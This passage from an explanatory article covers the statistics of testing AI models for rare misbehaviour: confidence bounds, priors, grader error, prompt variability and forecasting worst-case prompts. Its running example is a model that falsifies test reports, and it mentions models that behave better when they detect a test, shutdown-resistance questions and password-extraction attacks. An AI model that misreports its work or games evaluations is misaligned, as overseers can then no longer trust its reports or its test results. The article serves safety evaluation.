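|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 33 | 4.6%, or 1 in 22 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 333 | 0.46%, or 1 in 217 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,333 | 0.046%, or about 1 in 2,200 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 333,333 | 0.00046%, or about 1 in 217,000 | practically zero |

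A test of 1,000 runs would miss a misbehavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 about nine times out of ten. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

The rule of three's approximation causes little error. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) gives the exact bound for 13,000 clean trials as 2.9954/13,000, compared with the rule's 3/13,000. The rule's assumptions matter much more. It requires every run to have the same chance of failure, independently of the others, and many runs on a few prompts can carry much less information about other prompts than their number suggests. The bound also covers only the prompts and sampling settings in the test.

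### What the 95% refers to

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or even no complications. They called 3/n the "maximum risk", which is misleading because the true risk can be higher.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 models with 10,000 runs each, and every model has a true failure rate of 1 in 2,500. About 18 of the tests will show no failures by chance. For those 18 models, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 3,333, which is below the true rate. Tests with one or more failures give higher bounds, which here all lie above the true rate. The method is therefore wrong in about 18 cases out of 1,000, which is within the allowed 5%.

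The 95% therefore describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many tests, not the probability that one particular bound is correct. For the same clean log, that probability would be zero if all the company's models had a rate of 1 in 2,500, and 100% if none of them ever misbehaved.

The same mistake is common with all kinds of confidence intervals. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a reported 95% interval either contains the true value or does not, and that the 95% is how often such intervals would contain it over very many studies if all the assumptions were correct. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes the mistake to confusing what we know before seeing the data with what we know afterwards. The developer knows before the test that the method will probably give a correct bound, but that knowledge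 alone does not determine the probability that the bound is correct once the test has been run.

Experience does not seem to prevent this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of studies of how people read statistics, found misunderstandings even among those with long experience. More than four decades after his 1983 paper, Hanley suggests in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print* (Hanley, 2026) that teachers begin with examples that need less technical knowledge.

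If a model's failure rate is above 1 in 3,333, a test of 10,000 runs will produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A developer who sees no failures in such a test still needs a further assumption to conclude that the rate is probably below 1 in 3,333.

### How the prior changes the answer

That assumption is a prior distribution, which gives how probable each possible rate seemed before the test. Bayes' theorem multiplies each rate's prior probability by the probability of the observed result at that rate, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

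The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, the probability of each rate is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The mean of this distribution is 1/(n + 2), which is also the probability that the next run will fail, and 95% of the distribution lies below about 3/(n + 1). After 10,000 clean runs, the mean is 1 in 10,002, and the 95% limit is almost the same as the limit from the rule of three. With this prior, the developer can say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 3,333.

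But the uniform prior is a strange description of what the developer believed, because it implies a 50% chance that the model would falsify most of its reports. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) raise this objection in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* and show that other priors meant to express ignorance give different answers. One common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and near 100%. After a long clean test, it gives a 95% limit of about 1.9/n, compared with 3/n under the uniform prior. Priors that put even more weight on the extremes can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

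Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. They revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which doctors gave 167 patients a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on a scan, and none had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old agent caused such a reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, so Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was under 0.75%. Adding the 167 cases lowered the mean to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

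A prior with the right mean can still mislead if its shape is wrong. Statisticians often use beta distributions as priors. A beta prior with parameters a and b works as though someone had already seen a failures and b successes. Its mean is a/(a + b), and after a test, the new failures are added to a and the new successes to b. In the uniform prior, a and b are both 1.

Suppose two colleagues expect a model to falsify a report about once in 1,000 runs on average. Maya thinks that models vary moderately around this average, so she sets a to 1 and b to 999. Tom thinks that most models almost never do it and a few do it often, so he sets a to 0.1 and b to 99.9. His prior has the same mean, but half its weight lies on rates below about 1 in 170,000. After 10,000 clean runs, Maya's estimate of the rate is 1 in 11,000 and Tom's is 1 in 101,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of about nine because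 their priors spread differently around the same mean.

Tom's prior fits the view that a tendency to hide failures is a distinct feature that a few models have and most lack, while Maya's fits the view that every model hides failures at some small rate. Which view someone holds affects how much a clean test should reassure them, but the test does little to settle which view is right.

### One failure in 1,000 runs, or in 10,000

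One genuine failure shows that the model can misbehave, but untruncated sampling already implies this because it gives every possible output some probability. The failure is more useful as evidence against very low rates. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of seeing any failure in 10,000 runs would be about 1%. A developer who sees one therefore has good reason to think the rate is higher, unless someone picked this log out of hundreds because it contained a striking failure.

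The failure says much less about what the rate is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For one failure in 1,000 runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is the rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of showing one failure or more:

1 − (1 − p)^1000 = 0.025

The upper end is the rate at which a test would have a 2.5% chance of showing at most one:

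(1 − p)^1000 + 1000 × p × (1 − p)^999 = 0.025

Solving these gives about 0.0025% and 0.56%, or 1 in 39,500 and 1 in 180. The observed rate is 0.1%, but the upper bound is about 220 times the lower. One failure in 10,000 runs gives bounds a tenth as large, from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800, with the same ratio between them.

A test with 100 failures in 100,000 runs has the same observed rate as a test with one failure in 1,000 runs, but its interval is much narrower, from 0.081% to 0.122%. The relative precision depends on the number of failures, so a larger test helps mainly because it produces more of them.

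The first failure matters less to a developer who only wants an upper bound. It raises the one-sided 95% bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs with one failure, compared with 30,000 with none. The 95% confidence level no longer applies if the developer keeps testing until the count looks good enough, because the bound assumes that the number of runs was fixed in advance.

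A failure also brings people with different priors closer together:

| Prior | Estimated rate after 0 failures in 10,000 | Estimated rate after 1 failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 10,002 | 1 in 5,001 |
| Maya's (moderate variation) | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 5,500 |
| Tom's (most models almost never) | 1 in 101,000 | about 1 in 9,200 |

Maya's estimate is twice as high with one failure as with none, and Tom's is eleven times as high. Tom had thought the model was probably one of the many that almost never misreport, and the failure makes this much less likely.

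Counts this small are nearly useless for comparing models. Suppose one model fails once in 10,000 runs and its successor doesn't fail in 10,000. If both had the same failure rate, a single failure between them would be equally likely to come from either. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so detecting a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 would take about 370,000 runs per model.

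### How much evidence a clean test carries

In a preprint posted in July 2026, Kaur asks how far a test with no failures should move someone who is deciding between two specific failure rates. The measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the higher rate is true divided by its probability if the lower rate is true. A ratio below 1 favors the lower rate, a ratio above 1 favors the higher rate, and a ratio of 1 favors neither.

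Kaur's main example compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% on a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.999^520, or 59%, at the higher rate and 0.9995^520, or 77%, at the lower rate, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would then give the higher rate a probability of about 44%. With one failure, the ratio would be 1.54 and that probability would be about 61%, so neither result should change many decisions.

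A clean test becomes stronger evidence as the rates in question rise, because failures become harder to avoid by luck. To find where a clean test and a single failure carry equal evidence, let p be the higher rate and r the lower rate divided by the higher. A clean test moves the logarithm of the odds by about −np(1 − r). One failure moves it by ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). The two shifts have the same size when

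p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

With 520 prompts and r equal to one half, a single failure and a clean test are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 1.33 in 1,000. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean test below that rate and weaker above it. With 100,000 prompts, the two are equally strong at about 7 in a million.

Kaur presents this as a correction to people who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and notes that when the higher rate is 1%, a clean test of 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a test with one failure. The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because one failure also favors the lower rate. On average, 520 prompts would produce about five failures at a rate of 1% and between two and three at 0.5%, and one is fewer than either. Kaur acknowledges that a single failure starts to count in the model's favor once the higher rate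 is twice the balance point.

Both results in the main example are weak evidence partly because the two rates being compared differ only by a factor of two. A clean log of the developer's 10,000 runs is about 0.37 times as likely at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 10 million, which is modest evidence for the lower rate. One failure in the log is about 370 times as likely at the higher rate. But it is only 1.2 times as likely at 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 20,000, so it barely distinguishes those two rates. How much one failure shows depends heavily on the alternative rate, which people who argue over a rare output often leave unstated.

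Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to calculate a sample size. Suppose a regulator considers a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and thinks that releasing an unsafe one would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. To justify release, a test with no failures must then have a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. If an unsafe model fails at twice the rate of a safe one, the regulator needs 914 prompts when the unsafe model's rate is 1%, 9,203 when it is 0.1%, and 92,096 when it is 0.01%.

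These figures assume that the trials are approximately independent and that the same rule decides what counts as a failure throughout. Kaur also assumes that no feasible test exceeds 100,000 trials, and concludes that for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test with no failures could not halve the odds. That limit is a judgment about cost. A developer who repeats one short prompt automatically might afford many more trials, although they would measure only the elicitation probability for that prompt. The test prompts must also resemble what users send. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public benchmark, HarmBench, with about 9,000 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. As Kaur points out, this comparison shows little about whether the benchmark prompts resemble the requests of deliberate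 attackers, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users.

A test that tries hard to provoke the misbehavior can provide much more evidence than a passive one. Suppose a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against a model with the tendency and 10% of the time against a model without it. One failed attempt is then as much evidence against the tendency as about 2,200 ordinary prompts with no misbehavior, if a model with the tendency would misbehave on 0.1% of those prompts and a model without it never would. If the procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both, its failure is no evidence. A tester can estimate the first percentage by trying the procedure on a reference model known to have the behavior, but the estimate will be too high if the model under test behaves better whenever it detects a test, as some models can. Each trial must also be a complete, fresh attempt, so an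 expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The counts so far are of actual failures, but a developer with 10,000 reports usually relies on a grader (a person, a program or another language model) to find them. Graders can miss failures or flag accurate reports.

Missed failures loosen the bound. The share of real failures that a grader catches is its sensitivity, s. If the model fails at rate p, the grader flags real failures at rate p × s, and this is the rate that a clean test limits to 3/n. The bound on the model's own rate is therefore

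p ≤ 3/(n × s)

If a grader flags no failures in 10,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 3,333 for a perfect grader and 1 in 3,000 for one that catches 90% of failures. The bound is 1 in 1,667 if the grader catches half of failures and 1 in 333 if it catches 10%, the same as a perfect grader would give after 1,000 runs. For this reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on medical treatments, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a trial reports no adverse events.

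The grader's sensitivity also has to be estimated. A developer can plant false reports in the log and count how many the grader catches. If it catches 20 out of 20, the calculation behind the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity is at least 86%. Planted failures may also be easier to spot than real ones. A report that omits a failing test but describes the rest accurately looks ordinary, and a grader that misses this kind of omission will miss it in every run.

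False alarms matter more when the misbehavior is rare. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the grader catches 90% of failures, and it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 accurate reports. The share of flagged reports that are real failures is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.083

In a million runs the grader would flag about 90 real failures and 1,000 accurate reports, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Someone who counted every flag as a failure would put the rate at about 1 in 900, eleven times the true rate.

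Subtracting the expected false alarms would correct the estimate if the developer knew the false-alarm rate exactly. But if the grader wrongly flagged 1.1 reports in 1,000 instead of 1, the difference would be as large as the true rate of misbehavior, 1 in 10,000. When misbehavior is this rare, a 10% error in the estimated false-alarm rate can produce a false finding of misbehavior or hide a real one.

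Smith and colleagues worked through the same problem because Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies. About 13,000 babies in the same screening program had tested negative before her. If the test never gave false positives, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it gave them at a rate of 1 in 13,000, the chance that she had it was 4.9%, and at the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000 it was 1.7%. Smith and colleagues chose a prior for the false-positive rate with a mean of 1 in 1,000, updated it with the 13,000 negative results and calculated a 5.3% chance that she had the disorder. Follow-up tests showed that she did not.

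Their case shows that the upper bound isn't always a cautious estimate. Someone who assumes that the false-positive rate is as high as the data allow is being cautious about the test, but will underestimate the chance that the baby is ill. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the mean of the updated distribution to calculate that chance, and keeping the whole distribution for decisions that need more than the mean. Likewise, a developer who assumes the worst about a grader's false-positive rate will be too quick to dismiss a false report that the grader has correctly flagged.

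In the original log, the grader flagged one report in 10,000. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 would have flagged about ten, so this one is probably better than that. But a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 could explain the single flag without any misbehavior. The easiest remedy is to check the flagged report against the test results. If there are no test results, a second grader helps a lot, provided its mistakes are independent of the first grader's. With the error rates in the example above, about 99% of the reports that both graders flagged would be real failures. Two copies of the same language model, however, are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

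### Flight software and self-driving cars

Engineers who build safety-critical systems faced these limits long before anyone tested language models. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how these engineers set requirements for aircraft, where the probability of a catastrophic failure may have to be below one in a billion per hour of operation. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take about 340 years.

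Ricky Butler and George Finelli drew this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that majority voting among versions of a program written by separate teams does not remove the need for long testing. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and did so independently, they would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But nobody can assume that the failures are independent, because programmers may make mistakes on the same hard cases, and confirming independence at these rates would take about as much testing as the voting was supposed to save.

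Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with Bayesian reasoning. If someone starts with no useful knowledge about a program and it then runs for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again without failing is only about one half. The same calculation applies to a language model. After n clean runs, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) that the next n runs will also be clean, which is just over 50% for large n. A developer whose model had 10,000 clean runs should therefore not be surprised by a failure in the next 10,000.

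Aviation nevertheless has an excellent safety record, because engineers don't rely on testing alone. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers also need to understand how a system works and make a structured argument that it meets its requirements, with independent safeguards in case it fails to meet them. Bloomfield and Rushby note that such understanding is mostly out of reach for machine-learning systems, so developers fall back on methods that treat the system as a black box, and these "deliver very low confidence". They suggest surrounding a model with simpler components that engineers can verify. For the false test report, one such component would be a short program that reads the test results and blocks any report that contradicts them, without changing the model's disposition.

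Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States had caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it requires observing nearly 100 deaths.

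Language models are easier to test in some respects, because a short run costs little, a failure in a sealed test harms nobody, and thousands of runs can proceed at once. The advantage shrinks when each run is a long task. Showing that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million hour-long tasks would take 3 million clean runs, which 1,000 copies could finish in about four months. Companies often replace their models about that quickly. A replacement has different weights, so the old model's bound does not apply to it. The developer must either restart the count or justify a prior that carries over some of the old evidence.

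## Rare everywhere or reliable on a few prompts

All 10,000 runs in the original example used one prompt, so the single failure is evidence about that prompt's elicitation probability but tells us little about any other prompt's. Most safety tests instead spread their runs over many prompts and report one average rate, which can be the same for two models that behave very differently.

### Two worlds with the same average

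In world A, every prompt has a 0.1% chance of triggering the misbehavior. In world B, one prompt in 1,000 triggers it every time, and the rest never do. The average rate is 0.1% in both.

If a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random and runs each one once, each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in both worlds. Any given number of failures is therefore as likely in A as in B. In both, the expected number is one, and the test will show no failures 37% of the time and exactly one failure 37% of the time. The developer cannot determine which world the model belongs to by any analysis of these results.

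Running the failing prompt 100 more times distinguishes A from B, because we would expect 0.1 further failures in A and 100 in B. In A, there is about a 90% chance that none of the reruns fails and a less than 1% chance that two or more do. The first failure must be excluded from the new count because the developer chose the prompt for having failed. Including it would give a rate of at least 1 in 101, about ten times the true rate in A.

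*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one output per prompt mix up the effect of the prompt with the randomness of sampling. In world A, a developer who saw a prompt fail once and reworded it without rerunning the original would almost certainly get a clean result and credit the new wording, although the failure rate had not changed.

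### What each world implies about a disposition

World B fits a disposition with a narrow trigger. Even the simple conditional analysis attributes this disposition to the model, because the model would misbehave if given the failing prompt. Manley and Wasserman's proportion is 100% if C covers only that prompt and 0.1% if C covers all prompts, so the strength of the disposition depends on how broadly C is defined.

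The reruns do not show whether the trigger is the topic, the exact wording or a fault in the test. If someone had mislabeled a passing test as failing, for example, the model would report accurately in every run and the grader would flag every report. Reading a few of the 100 outputs is a quick way to find such a fault.

In world A, no prompt brings out the misbehavior more than any other. This could reflect a weak general tendency, like the carbon-14 atom's tendency to decay, or chance, like the fair coin's occasional run of ten heads. Rerunning the prompts can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict about 0.1 failures per 100 reruns.

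The difference also affects how failures can be fixed. In B, a developer can find the bad prompts and train the model on them, but in A there are no particular prompts to fix. A user who retries will nearly always get a good answer in A but will get the same failure in B.

### Real models fall between the two

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. A model like the one in A would have failed about ten times on practically every request, while a model like the one in B would have failed on very few requests but thousands of times on each.

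Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests with a single greedy answer, and at least once on 74% of them with 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, so more than four fifths of the requests still had no harmful answer. Rates evidently vary widely between prompts.

The shares are probably too high, because a language model graded the answers. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 safe answers, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model being tested never failed.

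Their test of rewordings shows that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. They had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. One rewording of a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02% to 45%. They also sampled 100 answers to the riskiest rewording of each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer on 61% of the requests, compared with 11% for the original wordings.

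A developer who reruns only the exact prompt that failed might get 100 clean results and conclude the failure was a fluke, even though a close variant fails half the time. Rerunning a few rewordings along with the original makes this mistake less likely.

### How many independent samples a test contains

Many tests use a few hundred prompts and run each one several times. Runs on the same prompt tend to give similar results, so an extra run on an old prompt adds less information about the average rate than a run on a new one.

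The within-prompt correlation, r, measures this agreement. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for grouped data in general, and with prompts as the groups it is

r = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts)

In world A, r is 0, because all prompts have the same rate. In world B it is 1, because two runs on the same prompt always agree. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out the consequences in 1965 for surveys that interview several people in each neighborhood. If a test has n samples in total and m samples per prompt, its effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would carry the same information, is

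n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For example, with 100 prompts, 50 samples each and r = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 5,000 samples count as about 463 independent ones. If none of them fails, the rule-of-three upper bound on the average failure rate is about 0.65%, compared with 0.06% if all 5,000 were independent.

Running the same prompts more often barely helps. As m grows, the effective sample size rises toward a limit of the number of prompts divided by r, here 100/0.2 = 500. Running 5,000 prompts once each would give an effective sample size of 5,000. The 10,000 runs in the original example used one prompt, so with r = 0.2 they would count as only five samples of the model's behavior across prompts.

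An example shows where the figure of 0.65% comes from. Suppose 3% of prompts fail in a fifth of runs and the rest never fail, so r is about 0.2 and the average rate is 0.6%. Fifty runs on one of the prompts that fail would almost certainly reveal the problem. But a random sample of 100 prompts has about a 5% chance of including none of them, in which case all 5,000 runs show no failures. A test with no failures therefore cannot exclude an average rate of 0.6% with 95% confidence.

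The formula is approximate because it uses only r, which doesn't fully describe how rates vary across prompts. If the rates followed a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound would be about 0.27%. The larger of the two bounds is safer when nobody knows how the rates vary.

A test that finds no misbehavior can't provide an estimate of r, because every result is the same, so the developer must take a value from elsewhere. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, measured an r of 0.258. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, and at that correlation the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. But naming people is ordinary behavior, and r for a rare misbehavior could be much higher or lower.

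Once a few prompts have failed, rerunning them gives a direct estimate. A prompt's chance of appearing among the failures is proportional to its elicitation probability, so the reruns give the worst prompts extra weight. The expected failure rate in the reruns is

average rate + r × (1 − average rate)

For a rare misbehavior, this is almost equal to r. If ten prompts each failed once and 1,000 reruns in total produced 200 more failures, r would be about 0.2. The formula correctly gives 0.1% in world A and 100% in world B.

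This suggests spending a limited budget in two stages, first running as many prompts as possible once each, then rerunning the few that failed several times. It also affects how to read published sample sizes. The 914 prompts that Kaur calculated for a regulator are roughly independent trials. Running 92 prompts ten times each would give about the same number of samples, but with r = 0.2 they would equal only 329 independent trials.

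The same limit applies to graders. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested models that rated the same item ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 among the repeated ratings. Ten ratings gave as much information as between one and two independent ones, so asking the same grader repeatedly does little to correct its mistakes.

Correlation helps in the common case where two models answer the same prompts, because differences in how risky the prompts are affect both models and largely cancel out of the comparison. *Who Gets Named* therefore did not widen its margins of error when it compared models.

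### Forecasting the worst prompt before anything fails

A failing prompt can be rerun only if testing has found one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a method for tests that found no failures. They noted that a single output shows only whether the misbehavior occurred, while a prompt's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the misbehavior, might be one in 100 or one in a billion. Two prompts that both produced a refusal can therefore differ greatly in risk, and the pattern of those differences may help predict what a larger set of prompts would contain.

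They forecast three quantities for n prompts in use. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if each prompt runs once. For 10,000 prompts, the two worlds would have these values:

| Measure | World A | World B |
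|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.1% | 100% (almost certainly) |
| Behavior frequency, 50% threshold | 0% | 0.1% |
| Aggregate risk | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Aggregate risk is as blind to the difference as one run per prompt is, while the other two measures show it clearly.

The forecast begins with the elicitation probability p of every prompt in a small test set. Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They pair each of the ten highest scores with the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high. For the top score in a set of 1,000 prompts, that share is about 1 in 1,000. Then they fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer prompts.

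Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples, makes a straight line a reasonable guess. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends toward one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of draws above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training, so the case for it depends mainly on whether the forecasts are accurate.

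The line means that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has 0.1%. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. After two more tenfold increases it is 3.9, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is about 2%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

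The main experiment tested whether models would give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Another model, without the usual safety training, wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, all from 2024 and now several generations old.

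A log-normal baseline, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecasts. The straight line depends only on the ten riskiest prompts. The errors below are average gaps in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Fit to ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
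|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk fell within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives the more favorable figure of 86% within one order of magnitude, for forecasts from about 900 prompts to 90,000.

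Underestimating risk is the more dangerous mistake, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The fit to the ten highest scores underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

A second experiment tested behavior closer to the false report. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would resist a temporary shutdown, under 100,000 different system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When the measure combined ten questions, the forecasts did no better than the baseline, with errors of 0.07 and 0.06. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

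Most of the results on dangerous substances are also limited because they define the elicitation probability as the probability of one exact sentence for each substance. A computer can calculate this in a single pass without sampling, but it leaves out other wordings that give away the same information. Angell and colleagues criticize this shortcut and instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer with importance sampling, which draws from a version of the model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference.

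Jones and colleagues ran a smaller check that avoids the shortcut. They sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for a baseline that assumed the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest. The error was much smaller than in the main experiment, but the forecasts extended to only 10,000 prompts, and the key terms had to be likely enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

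### Whether the line describes the model or the prompts

One objection is that the straight line may reflect the spread of prompts more than randomness in the model's outputs. Moving along the line adds new prompts, not repeated runs of old ones. Its slope therefore depends on how unevenly risk is distributed across a particular set of prompts, and whoever wrote them influenced that distribution.

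The original experiments give some support for this. In one test, Jones and colleagues compared prompts that two models wrote to draw out dangerous answers. In their example, prompts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher worst-query risk than prompts by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the risk also grew faster as the number of prompts increased.

In World A, every prompt has the same score, so there is nothing to extrapolate, and the highest elicitation probability stays at 0.1% however many prompts users send. Yet failures keep occurring, all of them caused by output randomness, and only aggregate risk captures them.

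The objection limits what the line explains, but it does not show that the forecasts are wrong. It also makes the method more relevant to the dispute over dispositions, because a steep line suggests the risk is concentrated in rare prompts, as in B, and a flat one suggests it is spread evenly, as in A. A developer would have to treat the slope as a property of the model and the source of prompts together.

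The method would fail in World B. A test set of 100 prompts would contain no trigger 90% of the time, and because every other prompt has an elicitation probability of zero, the test would then give no sign that a trigger existed. The method works only if risk rises gradually from ordinary prompts to the worst ones.

### Later tests of the forecast

Two later papers are relevant to the method but don't test its extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probabilities of individual rare events and suggests that they could be used as inputs to the forecast. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 rewordings, used a random 30% of them to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and found close agreement. But the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first, and both groups contained rewordings of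 the same requests, so this was much easier than predicting the worst-case risk among 90,000 new prompts from 1,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They chose these prompts because repeating the experiment on dangerous substances would have meant publishing hazardous material. They measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word for eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion weights. The forecast was too low for all eleven.

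This is a different behavior, in smaller models, on prompts from one dataset, so it does not overturn the original results. It is still a serious warning, because Schwarzer and Niekum also show that chance alone would normally make the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as a one-in-1,001 prompt, but on a logarithmic scale its score is, on average, rarer than that. This tends to make the fitted line too steep, which raises the forecast and may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

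Schwarzer and Niekum trace underestimates to two causes. Risk may rise faster among the rarest prompts than a straight line predicts, or the test set may lack a whole kind of prompt that users send. To demonstrate the second cause, they built an experiment in which a model had to keep a password secret. Optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. Because they designed this case to break the forecast, it shows how the method can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

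If a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on a rare kind, no forecaster that sees only common prompts can predict the rare scores, however well it fits the curve. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself until its scores on the riskiest prompts follow the line. On the WildChat prompts, a version of this training that changed the model very little cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. But the training needs examples of the rare kind of prompt, so it cannot help with a trigger that nobody has thought to include.

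## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Jones and colleagues base their forecasts on the elicitation probability of each test prompt. If that probability is one in a million, a developer would have to run the prompt millions of times to measure it by counting failures. Importance sampling, a long-established method for rare events, can need far fewer runs. The developer draws outputs from a second model in which the misbehavior is common, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

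### How reweighting recovers the rate
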